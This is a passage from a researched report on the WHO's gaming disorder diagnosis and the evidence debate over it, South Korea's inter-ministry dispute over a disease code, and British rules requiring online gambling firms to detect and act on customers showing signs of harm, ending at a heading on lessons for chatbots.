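Governments' interest was openly acknowledged. Saunders and colleagues write that WHO convened the meetings because member countries were concerned, that authorities in Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong helped convene them, and that WHO or national governments paid for participants' travel. Responding to members' health worries is part of WHO's job, and Reed's email does not show that the experts changed their conclusions to please anyone. A published account of how they graded the evidence would do much to settle the question, but judging by WHO's answer to Przybylski, one is unlikely.

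Chivers also objected that a global diagnosis makes no sense for a problem concentrated in one region. Vladimir Poznyak, the WHO official responsible for addictive behaviours, said in *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (Humphreys, 2019), an article in WHO's bulletin, that a literature review had found little difference in prevalence between regions. Yet the 2017 paper by Saunders and colleagues, which Poznyak co-wrote, stated that prevalence varied "importantly by geographical location" and put it at 10–15% among young people in East and South-East Asia.

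The games industry opposed the entry from the start. In March 2018 the Entertainment Software Association, the American trade body, called for a halt to the proposal, citing the doubts of academic critics (Intellectual Property Watch, *Video Gaming Industry Issues Attack On WHO's Proposed Gaming Disorder Classification*, 2018). While the entry was still a proposal, the association also stated that "common sense and objective research prove video games are not addictive" (quoted in Musetti, Floros and colleagues, *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, 2025). The critics it had cited disagreed. They accepted that some people's gaming is related to serious problems in their lives and thought a case for the diagnosis might be made later.

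Rumpf and colleagues warned that the critics' arguments could help the gaming industry as similar arguments once helped tobacco companies. They gave no evidence that any company had influenced the critics, who declared no conflicts of interest. The critics had already noted that a formal diagnosis helps clinicians obtain insurance payments and researchers obtain grants. The interests on both sides are a reason to examine the arguments closely, but they do not refute any of them.

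### The case against the diagnosis

Aarseth and colleagues (2016), in *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder proposal*, asked WHO to remove gaming disorder from the draft ICD-11. They thought that the research was poor, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that experts disagreed about the symptoms. They predicted that doctors would diagnose many healthy children, that researchers would try to confirm the disorder instead of asking where normal play ends, and that millions of ordinary players would suffer stigma.

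Ten commentaries followed, most of them in favour of the diagnosis. Van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues (2018), several of whom had signed the first paper, replied in *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder*, which gave more detail on the quality of the research. At least 19 publications had drawn on a single data set of schoolchildren in Singapore without always making this clear, so a reader could mistake one study for many. Of the dozens of papers in the field, van Rooij and colleagues knew of only three with openly shared data. Few researchers had registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it hard to know whether they had predicted a result or found it afterwards. Most studies had questioned broadly healthy students or volunteers from gaming forums, not patients.

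They also asked why WHO had singled out games. Their search of a psychology database found 229 articles on food addiction, 149 on video game addiction, 117 on sex addiction and 65 on work addiction. Nobody had proposed a "work addiction" entry for ICD-11. They thought a general category of behavioural addiction would be easier to defend at first, though it would have the same risk of misuse.

They had in mind ordinary players like Leon. Surveys had identified "highly engaged" gamers, between 1.1% and 10.9% of all players, who look like problem cases on the checklists but are not significantly impaired. Defenders of the diagnosis replied that it would apply only to clinical cases. Van Rooij and colleagues thought this was optimistic, because parents, schools and journalists also use medical labels, without a clinician's training.

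Their deepest disagreement with WHO was about cause. A person may play intensively and be seriously impaired without the gaming having caused the impairment, since depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder could lead to both. Van Rooij and colleagues proposed that clinicians treat the depression or anxiety first and see whether the gaming problem goes away. If it usually does, a separate diagnosis adds little. They argued that people could still get help in the meantime, since families see family therapists without having a "family disorder" and bereaved people receive counselling without a diagnosis.

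They also argued that WHO should have consulted players, people who had sought help for gaming, and their families. They thought children had an especially strong claim to be consulted, because the decision concerned one of their most popular activities and the United Nations convention on children's rights entitles them to be heard on matters that affect them.

### The clinicians' replies

Saunders and colleagues described young people seen in clinics who played for ten or more hours a day and suffered from lack of sleep, malnutrition, pressure sores and depression. One Hong Kong centre received 308 referrals for problematic internet use between October 2012 and January 2017, 63% of them mainly for gaming. In Japan, 28 facilities offered specialist treatment by 2016, five years after the first opened, and Humphreys counted 84 by 2019. The critics' remark that patients "can be hard to find"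 did not match what these clinicians saw.

The figures show that many families want help, but not that gaming caused the trouble, and the growth may partly reflect publicity and new clinics. A European population study cited by Saunders and colleagues comes closer to measuring harm. People whom interviewers identified as addicted to online games reported 7.5 days in the past year on which they could not work or carry on as normal, compared with 4.1 days for people with depression in a separate study. But the comparison does not separate the effect of gaming from that of any other disorder the players had.

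Saunders and colleagues responded to the concern about stigma by comparing gaming with alcohol. Millions of people drink without problems, and nobody concludes that doctors should ignore those who come to harm. Rumpf and colleagues made the same argument about binge eating disorder. The diagnosis might embarrass people who eat a lot, but dropping it would leave seriously ill people without care. Both comparisons work only if clinicians can tell people with a disorder from those without one, and the critics doubted that they could.

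In response to the argument about coping, Rumpf and colleagues, including Griffiths, used his comparison to people who drink to cope, whose doctors treat the drinking as well as the depression. The American manual treated drug and alcohol problems as secondary to other disorders until 1980, a view psychiatrists later abandoned. Rumpf and colleagues said that gaming often has to be treated first, because a patient may be unable to attend school or manage daily life until it is under control. They acknowledged that treatment studies were scarce and limited. A trial comparing gaming-first treatment with the critics' proposal to treat the depression first would test both claims.

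Saunders and colleagues denied that WHO's experts had taken the description "off the shelf" from drug disorders. WHO did leave out tolerance and withdrawal, which supports them on that point. But Musetti and colleagues cite a later review by Floros and Mylona, which found ICD-11's criteria for gaming disorder and gambling disorder essentially identical. If so, WHO avoided the drug criteria by reusing those for another addiction. The match could still be justified if the problem in both disorders really is impaired control, growing priority given to the activity, and persistence despite harm.

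Rumpf and colleagues also attributed the dispute to profession. Supporters came mostly from psychiatry, addiction treatment and public health, while many critics studied media, games or communication. Within the American Psychological Association, the division for addiction psychology welcomed the diagnosis and the division for media psychology objected. Profession does not fully explain the dispute, however, because the critics included a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Joël Billieux had warned against turning everyday life into illness, but he signed the paper by Rumpf and colleagues. Van Rooij and Kardefelt-Winther, who had written a definition of behavioural addiction with him, led the opposition. Billieux, Daniel King and others in the debate emphasised functional impairment. They thought that requiring it would let clinicians diagnose gaming disorder without also diagnosing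 enthusiasts.

Both sides appealed to caution. Van Rooij and colleagues wanted WHO to wait for better evidence because a false diagnosis does harm. Rumpf and colleagues cited the principle that health bodies should not let scientific uncertainty delay preventive measures. Whether it is worse to recognize the disorder too early or too late depends on how many people the diagnosis would wrongly include and how many it would help, and in 2018 nobody had good figures for either.

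### Which criteria separate illness from heavy play

*Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder* (2021), by Castro-Calvo and colleagues, addressed the first of these problems with a Delphi study, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds until enough of them agree. Twenty-nine international experts on gaming disorder completed three rounds, judging how well each DSM-5 criterion and each part of the ICD-11 guidelines distinguishes problematic play, how useful it is in practice, and how well it predicts the course of the condition.

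The experts concluded that tolerance and playing to escape a bad mood could not distinguish problematic players from others, and they also rated deception poorly. Leon meets five DSM-5 criteria but would meet only three if clinicians ignored tolerance and escape. The experts approved the ICD-11 guidelines except for diminished interest in other activities. Musetti and colleagues suggest that interest in other activities naturally varies widely in the general population, so a doctor may learn very little from Leon giving up the guitar.

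The study supports WHO's choice of a shorter list, but it measures agreement among people who already worked on gaming disorder. Scholars who doubt that the condition exists may have had little say in it. Only patients' histories can show whether the approved criteria predict who will still be ill a year later.

### How common it is, and how long it lasts

Estimates of prevalence have varied widely. *Exploring the prevalence of gaming disorder and Internet gaming disorder*, a 2020 review done for WHO after the vote, found figures from 0.21% to 57.5% in general populations. Much of this spread comes from differences in samples, questionnaires and cut-offs. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) analysed four surveys using the DSM-5 definition and found a prevalence under 1%.

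In September 2026, Nagata and colleagues examined 51 reviews that pool many studies and concluded that gaming disorder or internet gaming disorder affects 6–10% of adolescents and young adults worldwide. One of those reviews, from 2021, estimated worldwide prevalence at 3.05% across all ages. The estimate fell to 1.96% when it included only studies with stricter sampling, with a margin of uncertainty from 0.19% to 17.12%. Another review, from 2026, covered 149,601 young adults and estimated prevalence at 6.1%, from studies whose results ranged from zero to 63%. It rated fewer than one in ten of the samples as high quality.

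These totals mix the two definitions, so they do not show how many people meet WHO's. That number is probably much lower. In the South Korean cohort, only about one in six people who met the DSM-5 criteria also met the ICD-11 criteria, although a clinical cohort does not represent the whole population well.

It is also unclear whether cases last. Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama questioned about 6,000 people twice, six months apart. According to Chivers, nobody met the criteria for gaming disorder both times. If under 1% met the criteria at the start, as in the earlier surveys, the finding rests on fewer than 60 people. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the view that gaming disorder is an addiction like smoking.

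A later study by Hong and colleagues, which Musetti and colleagues describe, followed diagnosed participants for a year. The overall rate of gaming disorder hardly changed, but 60.4% of those participants had a different diagnosis at the end. Judgments of lost control, the feature that kept Leon out of the diagnosis, changed in 55.7% of cases. The researchers noted that many of their participants had mild problems, which tend to come and go.

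This instability undermines single questionnaires more than it does ICD-11 as written. A clinician who follows the twelve-month rule should already have excluded a student who played too much for one bad term. But the rule depends on patients and parents remembering a whole year accurately, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that even the central judgment about control is unstable. Nagata and colleagues report newer evidence of a smaller group whose gaming problems persist and impair their lives, and a diagnosis makes most sense for this group.

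### Where matters stood by late 2026

The cause of gaming disorder remains uncertain. Ferguson and colleagues analysed data on 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that problematic gaming was better understood as a consequence of other disorders, especially mood disorders and ADHD. Brain-imaging studies, however, mostly find patterns that overlap with those in gambling and drug addiction. Musetti and colleagues, who review both kinds of work, caution that the imaging studies' methods differ too much for their results to be pooled easily. Similar brain activity would also not show that games caused the condition.

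In research since the 2018 exchange, Nagata and colleagues find the strongest evidence for treatment with cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change the thoughts and habits behind a problem, but rate the certainty of the evidence across the field as low to moderate and call for more randomised trials. An international project led by WHO is developing standard screening and diagnostic interviews, which clinicians did not have when the diagnosis took effect. *Internet Gaming Addiction in Children and Adolescents*, a review from July 2026, recommends that doctors look for impairment and loss of control instead of counting hours of screen time.

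The American Psychiatric Association has not followed WHO. Charles O'Brien, who chaired the committee behind the 2013 entry, told Humphreys in 2019 that the classification was under review and could change. When *Cognitive Diagnosis Computerized Adaptive Testing (CD-CAT) for Adolescent Internet Gaming Disorder* appeared in April 2026, internet gaming disorder was still in Section III, with the same nine criteria and threshold of five.

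## South Korea's dispute over a disease code for gaming

South Korean authorities helped convene the expert meetings behind WHO's entry for gaming disorder. Yet seven years after the World Health Assembly's vote, South Korea's own classification of diseases still has no code for the condition. The health ministry wants to add one, the culture ministry opposes it, and they have disagreed publicly since 2019.

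### How a recommendation became a legal duty

South Korea's national list of diseases is the Korean Standard Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death (KCD). The national statistics office, Statistics Korea, revises it every five years. The office became the Ministry of Data and Statistics in October 2025. Its official introduction to ICD-11, *제11차 국제질병분류(ICD-11)의 소개 1부* (2021), counts 72 laws under 23 ministries that apply the KCD, so a new entry can affect laws that have little to do with statistics.

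WHO only recommends the ICD to its members. But under Article 22 of South Korea's Statistics Act, the country must prepare its own version when the United Nations or the World Health Assembly announces a standard classification of industries, diseases or causes of death, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Game Addiction = Disease' Introduction Approaches*. Cho Mun-seok, a professor at Hansung University, said in The Korea Times' *Should Korea classify game addiction as a disease?* (2024) that the Korean classification of diseases (KCD) had never left out a disease that WHO listed, and that gaming disorder would probably be included too.

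### What a code would change

Min-jun, a hypothetical 15-year-old in Seoul, plays all night, cannot stop, and no longer goes to school. His parents can already take him to a psychiatrist, who can treat him for depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) if he has either. They can also try one of the culture ministry's "Game Over-immersion Healing Centers" or a regional addiction centre under the health ministry. If South Korea adopted a disease code for gaming, the psychiatrist could record gaming disorder itself as his illness, the hospital could put it on an insurance claim, and officials could count him as a case. Insurers would still have to decide what treatment to pay for.

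BizHankook's *Minimum Safeguards vs. Stigma Effect* describes a 2024 public hearing where psychiatrists and the code's opponents argued over these effects. Lee Hae-kook, a psychiatry professor at the Catholic University of Korea, called the code a minimum safeguard that would give the health system a starting point for helping children, and considered the culture ministry's centres insufficient. Park Gun-woo, a neurologist at Korea University Anam Hospital, warned that a psychiatric record still carries a stigma. The code could get Min-jun treated but leave him with a stigmatizing record.

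The effects on schools are less clear, and Cho wanted someone to study them before the government decided. A school might treat Min-jun's absences as illness instead of truancy. Teachers might also start to suspect a disorder in pupils who simply play a lot.

A diagnosis would not by itself restrict any product, but game companies worry about what might follow. Heewon (2026), in *Gamers and Regulators Clash in South Korea Over Game Addiction*, a strongly pro-industry article on a trade site, predicts insurance mandates and rules designed for substance abuse. Park Jong-hyun, a law professor at Kookmin University, argues that by registering a disease, the state decides which illnesses deserve preventive spending. If he is right, companies have reason to expect further measures.

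### The case for the code

The health ministry argues that a code would let it survey how common gaming addiction is and settle the diagnostic criteria. It says this could even help the industry, presumably because a clear definition would separate ordinary players from ill ones. At the hearing, Lee Sang-kyu, a professor at Hallym University's medical college, relied on the WHO's twelve-month rule and a comparison with alcohol.

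Supporters also cite brain research. *게임질병코드 이슈를 헌법적 관점에서 봐야 하는 이유* (Hwang, 2022), an essay on the constitutional side of the dispute, summarises their claims that games act on the brain's dopamine circuits and that brain scans of heavy gamers resemble those of drug users. Neither claim establishes what caused a patient's troubles.

Psychiatrists have a professional interest in the outcome because a recognised disease brings patients, research and a market for treatments. In *정조은 대전성모병원 교수 “뇌자극 전자약, 게임·음식·술 중독 치료 보조수단 될 것”*, Im (2026) interviews a psychiatrist who expects electrical brain stimulation to become a supplementary treatment for addictions to games, food and alcohol. Im introduces gaming disorder as an official disease because WHO recognises it, then describes a shortage of drug treatments that the devices might fill. The devices may work as the psychiatrist expects, but WHO's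 listing is not evidence that they do.

### The case against it

When WHO adopted the diagnosis, the culture ministry held an emergency panel at the National Assembly. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *South Korean government split on gaming disorder*, the ministry said the science was insufficient and the diagnosis violated the right to cultural freedom and threatened the games industry. An official of the Korea Creative Content Agency, which promotes the industry, publicly regretted that the health ministry had represented the country at the WHO meeting and agreed to the diagnosis. A psychologist on the panel who treated unhealthy gaming considered such gaming a symptom of other problems, as Park Gun-woo did five years later.

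Game companies and players also object that gaming disorder has no unified definition or diagnostic criteria, and that researchers know too little about whether gaming causes lasting harm. The objection about definition and criteria is weak because ICD-11 supplies both, although those in the American manual differ. The objection about lasting harm is stronger because the diagnosis often changes within a year.

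Heewon reports that South Korea's 2021 mental health survey put internet gaming disorder at 0.8% of adults and alcohol use disorder at 5.3%. Opponents can cite the low gaming figure to argue that the problem is minor, while supporters can cite it to answer the fear that doctors would diagnose ordinary players in large numbers. The survey covered adults, so it does not show how many children resemble Min-jun.

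### The forecast of 8.8 trillion won

The most repeated argument against the code is the projected economic loss. The culture ministry told the hearing that the industry would lose 8.8 trillion won over two years, total production would fall by 12.4 trillion won, and 80,000 job opportunities would disappear. The Asia Business Daily's *[Column] Introducing Disease Code for Game Addiction* traces the 8.8 trillion figure to a foundation at Jeonju University. Kang Yu-jung, a lawmaker and former content critic, then used the figure to argue for a change in the law.

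A ministry with a stake in the dispute presented these forecasts, and the main one is hard to believe without more support. The Korea Times puts the industry at 20 trillion won ($14.4 billion), so a loss of 4.4 trillion a year would be more than a fifth of it. Roughly a third of the industry's sales come from abroad, based on Heewon's figure of $5.13 billion in exports for 2024. A Korean code would not directly affect foreign players, whose countries have been able to use WHO's entry since 2022. Most of the loss would have to come from healthy Koreans who gave up games because of the stigma, or from new regulation.

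The industry could also lose a fifth of its revenue if the people doctors diagnosed were its biggest spenders. That would strengthen the case for the code, because it would mean companies depended heavily on customers who could not stop.

The industry is still economically important, accounting for an estimated 50% to 70% of South Korea's content exports. Lee Hae-kook complained at the hearing that the contest was uneven, with the code's opponents spending more than 15% of their 22 trillion won in revenue on marketing. That spending mostly sells games, but it shows how much larger the industry's resources are than a psychiatry department's.

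### A council that could not decide

The Office for Government Policy Coordination, which handles disputes between ministries, responded in 2019 by announcing a consultative council of public and private members. The council met only 11 times in its first five years. Lee Dong-yeon, a professor at the Korea National University of Arts, said it mainly reviewed research projects and gave advice, with no intense debate between the two camps.

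The council also lacked the power to reject the code. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Disease Code for Gaming Disorder Not Enforced* (2024), the Statistics Act would have required the KCD to reflect the international list even if the members had agreed to leave gaming disorder out.

At its thirteenth and last meeting, in February 2025, the council gave up on a common position. The Asia Business Daily's *Is Gaming Disorder a Disease?* reports that its members agreed only to send their individual views to Statistics Korea, and that the council then dissolved. The coordination office was to consider a public hearing instead.

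### Two words in the Statistics Act

In July 2024, before the council collapsed, Kang proposed a bill to loosen the current Act, which requires a Korean classification "based on" the international one. Under her bill, officials would have to make the classification "with reference to" the international one, after consulting interested parties and experts. Park Jong-hyun thought it unfair for administrative agencies to follow an international organisation's standards against the public's will.

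The bill could weaken international comparisons of disease, a drawback its supporters seldom discuss. Countries use a common list so that they can compare their figures. In *「疾病、傷害及び死因の統計分類」（ICD-11 準拠）の告示について（報告）*, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare gives that reason for aligning its own classification with ICD-11. If every government dropped the diseases that a major industry disliked, the comparisons would be less useful.

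The bill might not achieve its purpose either. Statistics Korea reportedly told the council's last meeting that WHO's rules do not allow a country to adopt some ICD codes and leave out others. If that is correct, changing Korean law would not be enough. But that position is hard to reconcile with what Cho told the 2024 hearing, that countries adapt the ICD to their own circumstances.

### Treating gaming without a code

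The Mental Health and Welfare Act lists alcohol, drugs, gambling and the internet, but not games, as the concerns of addiction services. Yet Heewon reports that about 40 of the 60 regional addiction centres already treat gaming as a designated problem. In June 2025 the Korea Game Users Association, which represents players, petitioned the health ministry to remove that designation, with the support of 1,761 people. The association says that the ministry replied after the legal deadline and that the reply was irrelevant. Its president, Lee Cheol-woo, accuses the ministry of distorting the law.

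The ministry could respond that "internet" covers online games, which are what most worried parents have in mind. That reading is plausible for a game played online with strangers, but much less so for one played alone on a console. The association has said it will pursue "all available measures", which may include a lawsuit.

Because the centres offer counselling, psychiatrists cannot say that Min-jun has nowhere to go without a code, though counselling may be no substitute for medical treatment. The centres also give opponents reason to doubt that keeping gaming disorder off the list will stop officials from treating gaming as an addiction.

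### When the decision falls due

News reports have given different dates for the code. In 2020 The Asia Business Daily expected official recognition as early as January 2026. Articles in 2024 mentioned a draft due in 2025, and Heewon expected adoption by mid-2026. Some of these reports may have confused drafting a new edition with adopting it.

In July 2024 Statistics Korea told The Korea Times that the revision reflecting ICD-11 was due in 2030, not 2025. In a planning document from the agency, the ninth edition of the KCD also runs from 2026 to 2030, and the tenth will follow ICD-11. A code for gaming disorder could not take effect before 2031 on that schedule. WHO allowed a transition of at least five years from January 2022, so South Korea will still be using the older system well after that minimum has passed.

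The delay gives both sides time to produce better evidence. In ETNews' *어떤 증거가 나오면 의견을 바꾸겠는가* (2026), a column from October, the psychologist Lee Jang-ju asks what evidence would make each side change its mind. He opposes a hasty adoption and chairs a ruling-party subcommittee on the issue. He proposes six tests, which include these five:

- whether gaming disorder is distinct from problems such as depression, anxiety and family conflict
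- whether different methods of testing give the same verdict on the same person
- whether gaming actually causes the trouble at school and in daily life
- whether the trouble lasts
- whether a separate code helps people recover better than existing support does

These tests would improve the debate, but they are strict. Some long-established diagnoses might fail the first two, because depression and anxiety often occur together and different questionnaires for each condition identify different people. The last test is the most useful for a government, because a trial could compare patients' recovery under each arrangement without having to settle what a disease is.

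### One definition and two ministries

According to WHO, a category belongs in the ICD if there is sufficient evidence that the condition exists and the category is useful for the ICD's purposes. The two ministries had the same studies and the same three features of gaming disorder to consider. They disagreed about the evidence, but their views on usefulness matched their responsibilities even more closely. For the health ministry, a code is useful if it gets a boy like Min-jun into treatment. The culture ministry has to weigh what the label might do to millions of other players and to games as a leading export. *게임 수출은 이차전지급, 지원은 '사각지대'* (Park, 2026) reports that a ruling-party lawmaker wanted to make games a national strategic asset as recently as November.

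Better research could narrow the first disagreement but would not end the second, because no study can determine how much harm to an industry would justify withholding a diagnosis. Neither ministry has the authority to overrule the other. An official at the National Assembly told The Asia Business Daily in 2025 that the coordination office and Statistics Korea were passing the responsibility back and forth, and that the Assembly or the president's office would have to decide. That same month, President Lee Jae-myung told game executives that "games are not addictive substances".

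## Gambling operators required to spot harmed customers

South Korea's ministries disagree about whether a diagnosis would help or hurt players. British gambling regulation can work without settling that question, because online gambling firms must look for customers who may be coming to harm and act on what they find, whether or not a doctor has diagnosed anything. This is the closest existing practice to an AI company watching for harmful reliance, because the firm infers harm from how people use its own product.

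### Why gambling came first

The American Psychiatric Association first listed pathological gambling in 1980, among disorders of impulse control such as kleptomania. It later made gambling the first behaviour in the DSM-5 chapter on addictions, reasoning that gambling disorder resembles drug addiction in its symptoms, its effects on the brain's reward system, the illnesses that accompany it and the treatments that help.

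Gambling resembles drug addiction more visibly than most activities do. Some gamblers raise their stakes to feel the same excitement, become restless when they stop, and return the next day to win back their losses. Much of the damage also shows in their bank statements. A diagnosis of gambling disorder requires four of nine criteria. British gambling firms do not have to apply these criteria, but the regulator's warning signs include one of them, chasing losses.

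### Seven kinds of warning sign

Most online gambling licences in Britain require firms to identify customers at risk, act, and then evaluate whether the action worked. *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), published by the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, sets out how firms must do this. They must monitor customers from the time an account opens, using at least seven indicators of harm.

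| Indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Customer spend | Spending a lot compared with other customers |
| Patterns of spend | Binges, growing deposits, large sums on payday |
| Time spent gambling | Longer sessions, gambling overnight |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic betting, high stakes after a big win |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, complaints about not winning, requests for bonuses after losses |
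| Use of gambling management tools | Repeated time-outs, earlier self-exclusion (asking a firm to bar one's own account), limits too high to matter |
| Account indicators | Failed deposits, several payment methods, rarely withdrawing winnings |

Dean, a hypothetical 34-year-old warehouse supervisor, takes home £1,900 a month and plays online slots. He used to deposit £20 most weekends. Since his divorce he has deposited money two or three times a night, often after midnight, and he raises his stakes when he loses. Last month he lost £450. One card payment failed, and he emailed the firm to complain that he never wins and to ask for a bonus. He now shows signs under every heading except management tools.

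Firms must also consider a customer's circumstances, such as bereavement, illness, job loss or divorce. They do not have to screen everyone for these, but they must act on what they know. If Dean mentioned his divorce to customer services, the firm would have to take it into account. The Commission regards all gamblers aged 18 to 24 as vulnerable.

### From a pop-up to a closed account

The firm must match its response to the number and strength of the signs of harm. It might begin by showing Dean what he has spent and suggesting a deposit limit. If he carries on, it might phone him, direct him to support services and send him less advertising. It can then make him set a limit, set one for him, or impose a time-out. The last step is to close his account. When the signs are serious enough, the firm should skip the gentler steps.

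Once a customer shows strong indicators of harm, the firm must stop direct marketing and new bonuses, and its automated systems must act promptly, for example by blocking deposits until a member of staff has considered the case. The firm must tell the customer about any fully automated decision that significantly affects them, and let them contest it. The licence condition requires a manual review in every case, but under the guidance the review has to be substantive only if the customer objects, so someone who doesn't contest a mistaken block may never get a substantive review.

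Each firm decides what counts as a strong indicator, so a firm could set a very high threshold. To guard against this, the Commission requires each firm to interact with a minimum share of its customers over a year. That share is the problem gambling rate for the products the firm sells, which the Commission takes from a 2018 health survey. If the rate were 4%, a firm with 500,000 customers would have to interact with at least 20,000 of them. The minimum exposes a system that finds almost nobody, but a firm could meet it by contacting customers who aren't being harmed.

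### Checks on a customer's money

A gambling firm can see how much Dean spends but not whether he can afford it. Since 28 February 2025, the Gambling Commission has required firms to run a financial vulnerability check when a customer's deposits exceed withdrawals by more than £150 in a rolling 30-day period. The threshold was £500 for the six months before that. Firms look for signs such as bankruptcy orders or a history of unpaid debts, according to the Gambling Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2022 to 2023*, and need not repeat the check within 12 months. Dean is well over the threshold, but his check finds nothing because he has always paid his bills.

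The Commission decided in July 2026 to add a second check, the financial risk assessment. A credit reference agency would tell the firm about defaults, serious or multiple arrears, and any debt management plan. Helen Rhodes, who directs major policy projects at the Commission, gives the thresholds in *Financial risk assessments update* (2026). They are based on deposits minus withdrawals.

| Stage | Customers aged 25 and over | Under-25s |
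|---|---|---|
| First stage, largest firms only | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The lower first-stage threshold can also apply to other high-risk groups. None of this is in force yet. In November, Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* that the Commission would confirm the first-stage timetable at the end of the year.

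Rhodes justifies the assessments with evidence that high-spending customers are two to four times as likely as the wider population to have a debt management plan. Fewer than 3% of accounts would need an assessment at the final stage, and 97% of those assessments would require no documents from the customer. Dean would never be assessed, because at £450 a month he loses £1,350 in 90 days, less than half the final threshold, although that is nearly a quarter of his pay. Rhodes responds to such cases by arguing that credit data are too sensitive to share at lower levels of spending, and that firms must monitor everyone for other signs of harm anyway.

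### Firms that saw the signs and did little

Before the current rules, gambling firms did not contact most customers who lost heavily about safer gambling. NatCen, a British social research institute, and academics at the University of Liverpool analysed 139,152 online accounts from 2018–19. According to GambleAware, the charity that commissioned the work, 36% of accounts that lost more than £2,000 in the year had received a message or call about safer gambling. Only 0.84% had received a phone call.

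The Commission's enforcement cases include firms that saw signs that customers were being harmed and ignored them. In one case, a customer said he was struggling with his gambling and had recently been bereaved, and the firm kept offering him bonuses. In March 2023 the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million, then a record, after failures that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without checks. Rhodes wrote in 2026 that the Commission was still finding problems through its casework.

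These penalties enforce a duty that operators owe to the regulator. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) notes that the High Court ruled that gambling companies do not owe their customers a duty of care, despite what the licence conditions suggest. A customer whom an operator failed to protect may therefore have no legal claim for their losses.

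### How often the data get it wrong

Researchers test detection systems against the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a set of nine questions, such as whether a person has bet more than they could afford to lose. A score of 8 or more out of 27 indicates problem gambling.

For *Remote Gambling Research* (2017), PwC surveyed more than 160,000 customers of four British firms, and about 10,000 responded. PwC matched their answers to their account data and concluded that firms could identify problem gamblers accurately using 22 markers. But about three-quarters of the problem gamblers used more than one site, so each firm saw only part of their gambling and might mistake a heavy gambler for a modest one. Self-exclusion was also a poor guide to who had a problem, since 80% of self-described problem gamblers had never used it.

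*Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which had some industry funding, did the same for 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. Given one high-risk and one lower-risk customer picked at random, a model using only account data would rank the high-risk one higher about 75% of the time. Six months of data worked no better than 30 days. Adding survey answers about how many betting accounts people held and how satisfied they were with their gambling raised the figure to as much as 85%.

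The models in the study identified 65–76% of high-risk customers but also wrongly flagged 16–29% of the others. Only 33–50% of the people they flagged were high-risk. Heirene and colleagues therefore recommend using the results to offer proportionate support, not to label anyone a problem gambler.

When problem gambling is rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms. Suppose that 300 of a firm's 10,000 customers have a gambling problem, and that its model finds 70% of them and wrongly flags 22% of everyone else. It would find 210 problem gamblers, miss 90, and flag 2,134 people without a problem. Only about one flag in eleven would be right. A mistaken pop-up takes up a few seconds of a customer's time, so a firm can accept many false alarms when it is only showing pop-ups, but it would need much better evidence before freezing an account.

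The PGSI is an imperfect standard. In a Gambling Commission survey, 9% of people who scored 8 or more reported no adverse consequences for their finances. A model that flags such a person might match their PGSI result but be wrong about financial harm.

Much less is known about the systems that firms use. Marionneau and colleagues reviewed 31 academic studies and 11 company products, but could not properly assess the products because the companies published so little about them. Most of the academic models identified harm that had already happened. The review also cites an evaluation in which fewer than 1% of sports bettors crossed a risk threshold, far below the usual estimates of problem gambling online. *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (2025) calls for shared tests, which would let regulators compare systems.

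Even accurate detection would achieve little if the interventions did not work. NatCen is helping the Commission and the government evaluate the recent reforms, with first findings due by the end of 2026, according to SoloAzar's *UK Gambling Commission Advances Gambling Act Review Evaluation*.

### Objections and the regulator's replies

Customers object to betting companies seeing their credit records. Rhodes replies that firms may use the assessments only for regulatory, not commercial, purposes, and that the assessments do not affect credit scores. CMS's *Gambling White Paper Consultations* reports that the Commission dropped a proposal to make firms consider postcodes and job titles after customers warned that postcode data could lead to discrimination.

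Accuracy is a more serious problem. According to the law firm Harris Hagan, different credit agencies gave firms in the pilot differing results, without enough information to understand why. The Betting and Gaming Council, which represents the industry, complained that the Commission had not published a full evaluation of the pilot (Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*). Rhodes says the discrepancies most likely understate people's difficulties and that firms' current methods are much less consistent. That may be true, but outsiders need the evaluation to check it. The Commission has promised not to penalise firms for failing to act on an assessment during the early stages.

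Others ask why gamblers should face checks that car buyers do not. Rhodes answers that Parliament chose to regulate gambling partly because of the harm it can cause. This explains the Commission's authority, but a solvent adult who enjoys expensive bets may still resent the scrutiny. SBC News' *GambleAware raises concerns of gambling prevalence in UK's most deprived areas* (2022) reported that the NatCen and Liverpool researchers thought many of the highest spenders "will not have been people experiencing problems". The Commission prefers to inform customers before restricting them, which partly addresses this concern.

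Restrictions could also drive people to unlicensed sites, which offer no protection. Rhodes argues that the new assessments will reduce this risk, because many firms already demand bank statements and some customers leave to avoid sending them. This argument is convincing for wealthy customers who value their privacy, but weaker for customers in debt who still want to gamble after a firm blocks their deposits.

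The firms also have a conflict of interest. NatCen found that the top 20% of online gaming accounts by amount staked produced just over 90% of operators' revenue, so a firm that looks closely for harm is examining the customers who provide most of its income. Marionneau and colleagues describe a commercial product that uses the same customer-sorting algorithm to target help, target promotions and retain customers. Rhodes accepts that the assessments will reduce revenue, mainly from high spenders in financial difficulty, and considers this a necessary cost of protecting them. The Commission can fine a firm, but it relies on the firm to notice the harm first.

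### What carries over to chatbots

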